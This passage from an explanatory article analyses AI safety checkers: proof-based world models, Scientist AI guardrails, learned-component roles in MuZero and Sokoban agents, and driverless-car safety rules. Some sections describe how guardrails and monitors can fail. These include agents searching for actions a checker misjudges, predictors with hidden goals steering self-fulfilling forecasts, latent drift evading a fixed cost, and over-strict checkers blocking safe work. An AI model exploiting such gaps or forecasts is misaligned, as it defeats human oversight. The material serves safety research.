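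$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{adequate}) + P(\text{inadequate}) \le 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001$$

The total is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure on the certificate. Improving the proof to one in a billion would only lower the bound to 0.001000001, while halving the chance that the model is inadequate would nearly halve the bound, so most of the effort should go into the model.

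The one-in-a-thousand figure is also hard to establish. To support it at 95% confidence, a team would need about 3,000 independent cases without a modelling failure, and those cases would have to resemble the actions the agent proposes. A planner that exploits errors in a world model proposes unusual actions, and the failure rate for those could be far higher.

A proof based on an imperfect model gives a weaker guarantee over longer tasks. In a footnote, the paper considers a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, so that a proven specification holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, this bound falls from 90% after 100 steps to 37% after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising an agent for a limited period, monitoring whether the world still fits the model, and switching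 to a trusted backup if it doesn't.

### Can anyone write an adequate world model?

The strongest criticism concerns the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that verification works by deduction from a complete set of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI system in the real world. The paper adds that engineers have known about these practical limits for decades.

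How much Dickson's objection matters depends on the task. It has little force for translating a program from C to Rust, one of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues list, because the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain security flaws. However, attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

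Another application is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which requires a world model that describes how molecular structures cause disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that such proofs would need biology roughly a thousand years ahead of today's, and notes that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

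Proponents of checking an AI's actions against a world model give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the safety guarantee then weakens to match. Second, any other safety method also rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI that could reliably carry out elaborate harmful plans would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible.

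The last reply is the weakest. An agent planning a cyberattack needs to find only one method that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out all of them. The agent's own model might be a neural network that nobody can interpret. For human behaviour, the paper says there may be an unavoidable tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability, and proposes listing everything a person might do and proving that the specification holds in every case. That can be very restrictive. For example, if people may walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction, even a robot that stands still would have to start at least 3.8 m from everyone to guarantee that nobody comes within 0.8 m of it for two seconds.

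Supporters can point to small successes, such as one described in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk. Researchers took a neural network that had learned to add numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls it a toy example, and Dickson's objection doesn't apply to it because addition has complete rules.

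### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should only operate through a verified "gatekeeper".

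By late 2025 ARIA had dropped a central part of the plan, which was to fund teams to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* had scheduled the work from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said he had thought that probably no team would succeed in the selection. He also expected general AI progress to supply many of the required capabilities anyway.

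In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to mathematical tools instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

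The new plan is to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs. One part would work like a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and others would help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them. In May 2026, the tooling work was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The thesis described the toolkit as something to be built by the end of 2027. In August, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still invited proposals, which were reviewed quarterly.

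The change moves the programme towards tasks like code translation, where an adequate world model is easiest to write. Even *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports verified software tools, though not as a substitute for making general AI safe. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that a gatekeeper could assess an agent that deals with people, markets or living cells.

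### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of checker in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI would predict what agents do and what their actions cause, without pursuing goals itself. LawZero, a nonprofit organisation where Bengio is scientific director, is developing it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the current design:

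1. Software rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the owner wrote on 3 May that the bridge is safe". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all this evidence. It has to consider "the bridge is safe" as one possible explanation of what the owner wrote. Another might be that the owner wanted to reassure investors.
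3. For harder questions, a second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over them.
4. When the system is about to release an answer or act, ordinary program code asks the Predictor about the risk and blocks the output if the risk is too high.

The rewriting matters because a network that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate its flattery and lies. This design treats a lie as evidence about the person who told it. The 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting software must do but doesn't supply a finished algorithm.

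A simple guardrail would block any action whose probability of harm exceeds a fixed limit. The 2026 version compares acting with doing nothing, since refusing to answer a doctor may also cause harm. It blocks the output if acting raises the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a threshold. If an action raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, the log-odds rise by 0.69. If it raises the probability from 30% to 31%, they rise by only 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the first action and allow the second, which adds 10,000 times as much risk. A designer using this rule would probably also need to limit the absolute increase.

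### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), provides the mathematics for a guardrail of this kind. The checker doesn't know which theory of the world is true, so it gives each theory a prior probability and updates this with data to get a posterior probability. To judge an action, it uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

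The checker ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $T_\alpha$ be the theories it keeps, $\tau^*$ the true theory, $H$ the event of harm and $x$ the situation and proposed action. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(H \mid x, \tau) \qquad \text{provided that} \quad \alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

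where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory. The proof relies on the fact that data produced by the true theory rarely make that theory look very implausible. The chance that its posterior ever falls below 1% of its prior is at most 1%. The bound covers every step and every action at once, so $\delta$ doesn't accumulate as the agent keeps working.

Suppose an agent wants to open a valve in a chemical plant, and four theories of the plant started with equal priors of 25%:

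| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 3.6%, so a guardrail that applies a 5% limit to the average would allow the action. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps A, B and C and blocks the action because C predicts 20%. But the condition on $\alpha$ then requires $\delta$ to be above 20%, which is a poor guarantee. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, $\delta$ only has to be above 4%, but the guardrail also keeps D and treats the risk as 90%.

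With a realistic number of theories, the true one might have a prior of one in a million. For $\delta$ to be 1%, $\alpha$ would then have to be below one in 100 million, and any theory with a posterior above that could block the agent. A second version of the bound avoids choosing $\alpha$ by using the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. However, it needs independent data from a fixed source and holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

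Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the checker can calculate the posteriors, and that somebody has defined harm. If the true theory isn't on the list, the checker may converge on one that predicts ordinary events well but rare accidents badly.

The team tested the guardrails on a simulated game with ten levers. Pulling a lever gave a random reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better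 and sometimes worse. The experiment confirms that the bound can keep an agent safe, but it gives little reason to prefer the cautious guardrail to a well-calibrated average.

### Could the predictor acquire goals?

A checker with its own goals could deliberately approve harmful actions. Rewarding a network for the consequences of its answers would encourage such goals, so the 2026 design forbids this. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions based on their effects in use. They can add later observations to the data for a future training run, but only as more facts to explain.

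Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 would push it up from both 5 and −5. Their symmetry condition rules this out, because a predictor that pushes the number up at 5 must push it down equally at −5. The condition still allows a predictor to steer the number towards 0, because that goal is symmetrical.

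The condition applies to the training process, and a network might still acquire goals by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. It groups all possible Predictors into bands by how well they do in training, and considers the share of dangerous ones in each band:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share by. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by 100 million, the chance could be as high as 10%. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if there is good reason to think both values are small. The paper argues that dangerous Predictors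 are rare because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers or very large errors, and that there is no reason to expect training to favour such Predictors.

This is a plausible argument against a long-running conspiracy by the Predictor, but it is less reassuring for a guardrail, which might approve a single catastrophic action through an honest mistake. The paper excludes such mistakes from its scope, along with human misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. It also acknowledges that outside tests can hardly certify the symmetry condition.

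The theory is LawZero's main published result so far. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no measurements. Its claim that there is no tradeoff between accuracy and safety goes further than the theorem. Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

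Guaranteed Safe AI is less exposed to this problem because the program that checks proofs is too small to contain a hidden goal. But a learned world model could contain one, and an AI that helps write the specification could leave a gap it could exploit. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to audit the model and the specification. They also suggest training the AI that searches for proofs only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a theorem prover.

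### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. Publishing 2% would keep customers calm and make 2% correct, while publishing 95% would lead them to withdraw their money and make 95% correct. A predictor with a hidden preference could therefore choose either forecast without losing accuracy. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary program code with written criteria that people can inspect.

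Sometimes no forecast is correct because publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 20%. Any lower forecast leaves the real chance at 80%. The best forecast the system can publish is 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points. The 2026 paper proposes choosing the forecast with roughly the smallest error in such cases.

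If a guardrail wrongly blocks a class of actions, the data that would correct it is never collected, as with the pessimistic planner that never tried the loading yard. Developers would have to try some of the blocked actions in a simulator or another controlled setting.

The same difficulty can make a certificate out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. A world model built from earlier behaviour would then underestimate the risk. Their definition requires the world model to cover all relevant effects of the AI system, including this change in how people drive, but engineers might only discover the change after deployment.

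### Blind spots that the agent and the checker share

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in $n^2$ cases. For example, if an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and the checker misses 1% of harmful actions, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 decisions.

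Now suppose that 10% of the harmful proposals come from a gap in data that both models learned from, such as a chemical reaction that neither has seen. The checker misses all of these and 1% of the rest:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.000109$$

About one harmful action now gets through in every 9,200 decisions, 11 times as many as before. Even if the developers make the checker perfect on all the other cases, the rate only falls to one in 10,000. Giving the checker different data or sensors would help more. Large models often learn from much of the same text, so a checker from another company may be less independent than it appears.

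A team should test the checker and the agent on the same cases and report the checker's miss rate separately for those the agent gets wrong, because the overall rate can hide errors the two share. Suppose a team collects 200 dangerous actions, of which the agent recognises 150 as dangerous. The checker misses 3 of those 150 and 15 of the other 50. Its overall miss rate is 9%, but the rate is 30% for the actions whose danger the agent doesn't recognise, which are the ones it is most likely to propose.

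The agent and checker can also rely on the same false record of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when somebody records it. Both theories fit the data equally well until the records first fail. With a small enough $\alpha$, the cautious guardrail would probably keep both. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt. A checker that used only the most probable theory might approve it.

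A capable agent may also search for actions that the checker misjudges. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover adversarial queries, although an agent that wants approval has an incentive to produce them. A proof checker is much harder to exploit this way than a neural network, but the agent can still look for gaps in the world model that the proof relies on.

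### The cost of strict thresholds

Small risks add up over a long task, as in the robot's ten-step plan in the yard. In the lever game, an agent that accepted a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would have a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 actions, an agent would need to limit the risk of each action to about one in a million. Few learned predictors can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 10,000, and a checker that consults every plausible theory will almost always find one that predicts a risk above the one-in-a-million limit.

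Bengio and colleagues recognise that some simple theories may wrongly imply that a harmless action is dangerous, however much data the checker collects. Nobody has yet bounded how much useful work this would prevent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. Designers could also reserve the strictest limits for irreversible actions, so that an agent could freely edit a draft but not delete the only copy.

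Guaranteed Safe AI has a similar drawback, because a verifier may fail to prove that a safe action is safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that relying on verified tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive, and a developer with a slow, cautious checker might well lose customers to one without. *Provably Safe AI* responds that governments should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as they ban the sale of drugs without them. Such a law would reduce the competitive pressure wherever governments enforced it. But regulators would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a world model is adequate, and a developer could appear to meet a numerical limit by being too optimistic about its world model.

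## Whether learned parts keep their assigned roles

Engineers know what a hand-written world model calculates. If they train the model instead, the label "world model" only describes the job they wanted it to do, because a part can sometimes reduce the training error by doing something else.

### How one part's error changes another

Training adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, the same method some planners use to adjust their actions. Joint training adjusts several parts together to reduce a shared error, so a mistake in the critic can change the world model. In separate training, engineers train one part and freeze it before training the next.

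Suppose a delivery robot's world model predicts the robot's speed, and its critic turns that speed into an energy cost. The world model multiplies the true speed $v$ by a number $w$, the critic multiplies the result by $k$, and both numbers should be 1. The world model starts out correct, but the critic starts with $k = 2$, so the predicted cost is twice what it should be. The joint error is:

$$\text{error} = (k\,w\,v - v)^2$$

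This is zero whenever $kw = 1$, so training does not favor the correct pair. If it adjusts both numbers in small steps, it ends at about $w = 0.55$ and $k = 1.82$. The cost predictions are right, but the world model outputs only 55% of the true speed. A guardrail that reads this output and enforces a limit of 1.5 m/s would let the robot drive at 2.7 m/s.

Separate training would have kept $w$ at 1 and corrected $k$. Engineers could also block the critic's error from reaching the world model, or add to the error a term that compares predicted and measured speed.

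The case for joint training is that it produces parts that work well together. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues argue that an agent with separately trained parts can't adapt its representation or world model to planning, so modelling errors may compound. At DeepMind, they trained all the parts of their program MuZero together.

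### What MuZero's world model learns

MuZero has three networks. One turns observations into a latent state, one predicts the next latent state and the immediate reward from an action, and one reads a policy and a value from each latent state. The value is an estimate of future reward, so it does the job of a critic. A tree search then explores possible moves, starting with those that the policy favours. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the training loss is:

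$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_k) \,\Big]$$

Here $r_k$, $v_k$ and $p_k$ are the reward, value and policy predicted $k$ steps ahead. The targets are the observed reward $u$, the later return $z$ and the move probabilities $\pi$ that the search produced. $K$ was 5. No term compares the latent state with an observation or with the true state of the game.

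This works very well for playing games. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. But the loss does not penalize omitting a fact from the latent state if that fact never affects the score, and a guardrail may need such a fact.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero's learned model on behaviour unlike the agent's own. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then had the model predict, from sampled states, the total reward for every possible action sequence of eight steps (for the pole) or four steps (for the other two). The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to grow clearer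 with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

The same team then removed the policy's suggestions, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value network with simulated play inside the model. With MuZero's model, this search did much worse on the pole task than it did with the true model, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. The policy had been keeping the search among familiar actions, where MuZero's model is more accurate.

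Giving such an agent a new objective therefore raises two problems. The model predicts rewards for the old task, and the new task may require actions that the old policy rarely took. Separate training would solve only the first, because the policy still determines which experiences the world model learns from. He and colleagues studied only three deterministic tasks and the original MuZero loss, and note that models trained with additional losses may generalise better.

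### Making the latent state readable

One such loss trains the model to reconstruct what the agent sees. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into images. The decoder had little overall effect on play. With it, for example, the agent was slightly stronger at Go but scored 359 points at Breakout, compared with 383 without it.

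The decoded Go boards were accurate for a few predicted moves but blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, errors grew quickly beyond the five steps used in training and were worst for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when the model was only encoding the current screen. The agent still played well, so its latent state probably held some information about the ball that the decoder couldn't recover. A person monitoring the agent through these images would not have seen the ball, which is central to the game.

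Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses like MuZero's can also be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one if the model makes random predictions. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to step into a robot's path, an outcome worth 0, or out of it, worth 10. A correct model predicts each outcome half the time. The loss compares one random prediction with one actual outcome, so the two differ half the time, with a squared error of 100, and the average is 50. A model that always predicts an in-between state worth 5 has an average squared error of 25.

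Their correction subtracts the variance of the model's own predictions. In this example the variance is 25 for the correct model and 0 for the in-between model, so both now score 25. The corrected loss no longer penalises the correct model, but gives it no advantage either, because both models get the average value right. That is enough for a critic that estimates average reward, but not for a guardrail, because the in-between model never predicts a collision.

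### Planning inside a policy

A part can also do more than its label suggests. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. Researchers had trained a recurrent network called DRC to play it using only reward, with no world model and no search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the network plans internally.

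The team used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only 32 numbers from the matching position in the network, yet did far better than a probe given the board itself. Displayed together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that was blocked. The predictions also became more accurate when the team made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

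A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the team also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

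| Layer of the network | Agent rerouted, probe patterns | Agent rerouted, random patterns | Box rerouted, probe patterns | Box rerouted, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns rerouted the agent surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets. The box result at layer 3 is the most convincing because random patterns almost never worked there.

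*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined another DRC network and found that individual channels hold its plan. Each channel is a grid of numbers covering the board, and a high number in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. When the team erased the values that 59 plan-carrying channels kept from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 plan-carrying channels chosen at random.

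This is strong evidence that a network labelled "policy" can contain both a planner and part of a world model. In LeCun's agent, Mode-1 habits might then involve planning that the cost module never evaluates, which is another reason to place the safety filter directly in front of the actuators. The evidence comes mainly from one puzzle and from networks whose internal grid matches the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Neither team found a network pursuing any goal other than solving the puzzle.

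### A fixed cost that reads a changing latent state

LeCun's design has a related problem because its intrinsic cost is fixed but scores predicted latent states, whose meaning can change as the encoder learns.

Suppose a latent state has two numbers, the distance to the nearest person in metres and the robot's speed in metres per second. A fixed cost function penalises any state whose first number is below 0.8. When a person is 0.5 m away and the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, the latent state is (0.5, 1.5) and the cost is high. Further training might rotate the latent space by 90°, so that the same scene becomes (1.5, −0.5). The first number now represents speed instead of distance, and because it is above 0.8, the cost function no longer penalises the state.

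Many training losses can't detect such a rotation. If $R$ is the rotation, and the predictor $P$ changes to match, then:

$$\lVert R\,P(z_t, a_t) - R\,z_{t+1} \rVert_2 = \lVert P(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

The prediction error stays the same because a rotation preserves distances. Real drift would probably be gradual and spread over hundreds of numbers, which would make it harder to notice.

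Engineers can prevent drift by freezing the encoder before they build the cost function, as Assran and colleagues froze theirs before training a predictor for robot arms. But a frozen encoder can't learn to represent anything new, so if it leaves out the direction a cube faces, later experience won't add it.

Updating the encoder slowly is a compromise. In the discussion under Byrnes's critique of LeCun's design, Leventov argued that "immutable" could mean "learning very slowly". The rest of the agent, and the people who oversee it, would then have time to adjust to each change. He suggested that the higher levels of the world model might have to stay almost the same over any five-year period, which would rule out the continual learning that LeCun wants. Slow drift also adds up unless somebody corrects for it.

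The remaining option is to retrain the cost after each change to the encoder. Engineers could keep a set of labelled scenes, encode them again and fit the cost to the new latent states. This requires labels that cover every hazard, and the cost is then no longer immutable, so anyone who can alter the labels or the retraining can alter the agent's drives. Running the old cost on the labelled scenes after each update, and undoing the update if the scores change too much, takes less work but only detects drift that affects those scenes.

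A separate encoder for the guardrail, like the one Mootz and colleagues tested, keeps drift in the main encoder from affecting the guardrail. But an encoder needs an image, and there are no images of future states, so the guardrail would also need its own predictor to judge a plan several steps ahead.

### The dispute over labels

One of Byrnes's readers disagreed with him about how informative labels such as "actor" and "critic" are, arguing that they are misleading. In the reader's view, the actor and the critic probably each contain a specialised world model and some ability to plan, and the actor's values may differ from the critic's output. The world model can also learn to plan and value outcomes unless designers prevent it. The reader concluded that researchers should ignore the labels and study the architecture and the training.

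Byrnes replied that each part may be a mess of a trillion unreadable numbers, but it matters that there are two parts and that people know where each is stored, what its job is and what updates it. This allows interventions that a single network does not. He thinks the main danger is the one in his critique, where every part does its job but the objective is wrong. He thinks a planner hidden inside the world model is unlikely in this type of agent, and that designers could guard against it.

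The reader answered that planning inside the critic wouldn't be unusual, because the actor and the critic are each defined in terms of the other. To estimate future cost, a critic has to account for what the actor will do.

The Sokoban results are evidence that a learned policy can take on a role it wasn't assigned, since planning emerged in a network that nobody had designed to plan. They are weaker evidence about world models, because a policy gets more reward if it plans, whereas a world model trained only to predict gets no reward for steering the agent. Byrnes's point about what updates each part is therefore his strongest, but it depends on how the designer trains the agent. In MuZero, the world model learns from errors in the value and the policy, so people can infer much less about what it does from where it is stored.

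### Whether explicit planning makes an agent easier to interpret

The essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that LeCun's design would make interpretability much easier. If the agent plans explicitly with a purely predictive world model, people could read the predicted states and reject a plan that contains a catastrophe. Each action would also have a clear causal explanation, which is that the agent predicted it would lead to a low-cost state.

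The essay's author adds the condition that the world model and actor must remain separate after training, which the author says LeCun assumes but doesn't defend. If designers train the parts together, the world model or the configurator could learn an implicit policy. LeCun never directly says that training is end-to-end, but the author suspects some joint training because the configurator has to learn to adjust the other parts. The author also notes that the cost's gradient can pass through the world model. This is weaker evidence of joint training, since a planner can use the gradient to improve its actions without changing the model's weights.

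Readers objected that the latent state would still consist of unexplained numbers. One said instead that interpretability looks extraordinarily hard in this design and even harder in others. The Sokoban studies complicate that comparison, because researchers read a plan from a policy using probes of only 160 parameters each. However, the researchers already had a good idea of what to look for, and the board served as a natural map of the network. With an explicit planner, engineers at least know where to find the predicted states.

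An agent's log of predicted outcomes also may not explain why it acted if it would have taken the same action without planning. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks. Agents that searched during training but acted without search afterwards kept a median of 90.3% of the full agent's performance, because their policy had learned most of what the search had found.

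### Testing the separation

Engineers can test whether a part does its assigned job by changing it and checking that the agent's behaviour changes as the label predicts. For the delivery robot, they could try the following:

| Test | What the engineers do | What the labels predict |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Replace the learned world model with an accurate simulator | The robot does at least as well |
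| Freeze | Stop updating the world model while the critic learns | The critic still learns to estimate costs |
| Ablate | Remove the predicted positions of people | The robot can no longer plan around people but still knows where it is |
| Intervene | Change a prediction so that route B passes through a person | The robot takes route C |

Hamrick and colleagues swapped MuZero's learned model for the real simulator, which raised performance by a median of only about 2 percentage points when agents used 25 or more simulated moves per decision. This result alone could mean that the learned model was nearly perfect or that the agents hardly needed a model when they acted. The strong performance of some agents without search suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, although search remained important in Go and in one control task.

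The same team replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even when the agent used the real simulator and the value network was the only learned part still in use. In Sokoban, the agent did substantially worse than its policy did alone. The value network was apparently unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes, so it worked as a critic only with a planner that avoided those actions. An engineer who upgraded only the planner could therefore make the agent worse.

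Ablation needs more care, because removing any part can put a network in a state that never occurred in training. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this problem by erasing only a channel's memory and letting the network recompute the rest from the current board. They also ablated equal numbers of channels from each group, so that the larger group wouldn't have a greater effect simply because of its size.

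The most direct way to test whether a guardrail or planner uses a prediction is to change the prediction and see whether the decision changes. Suppose engineers take 200 recorded scenes in which a robot chose route B and alter the prediction to show the robot hitting someone on that route. If the robot switches to route C in only 60 of them, its choice mostly doesn't depend on the prediction. Some language-model agents fail in this way. A robot that switches in all 200 uses its predictions in those scenes, but its choices may not depend on them in others. Engineers should therefore include rare and unfamiliar scenes, and repeat the tests whenever they retrain a part, because retraining may change what each part does.

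## Driverless cars as a deployed example

Among decomposed agents, driverless cars have the longest record on public roads. Two of their accidents are especially informative because investigators had logs from each component and could trace an error from one to the next.

### What passes between the stages

The classic driverless car runs a software pipeline in which each stage uses the output of the previous one. Perception, the car's state estimator, turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects. Prediction forecasts one or more future paths for each object. Planning chooses the car's trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. A safety check can then change or replace that trajectory before the car steers or brakes.

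The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such pipeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Readings from a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), 8 radars and 11 cameras | Tracked objects, each with a position, a speed and a type: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" |
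| Prediction | Each object's type and past positions | Possible paths, based on what such objects usually do |
| Planning | The predicted paths and a mapped route | Steering and speed |
| Safety check | A likely collision that only hard braking could prevent | A one-second pause, then braking or an alarm |

An engineer can easily inspect the pipeline by comparing the object list with the video. But the later stages receive only this list, so if perception records a person as an "other" object with no speed, they must work from that description.

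### A following distance with a proof

Safety checks need a rule for what counts as safe. The best-known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it, so no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes one. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the goal of RSS as rules that guarantee collision avoidance "as a mathematical theorem".

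One rule is not to hit the car in front. The minimum gap between the two cars is:

$$d_{\min} = \Big[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\Big]_+$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

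Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, $a$ is 3 m/s², $b_r$ is 4 m/s² and $b_f$ is 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the rear car travels up to 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s.
2. It then needs $21.5^2 / 8 = 57.8$ m to stop.
3. The front car stops within $20^2 / 16 = 25$ m.
4. The minimum gap is therefore $10.4 + 57.8 - 25$, or about 43 m.

When the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car has 0.5 s to respond and must then brake until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. Every dangerous period starts with a gap just large enough for this response, so none can end in a collision. The proof resembles the one for backup controllers, where each safe state leads to another.

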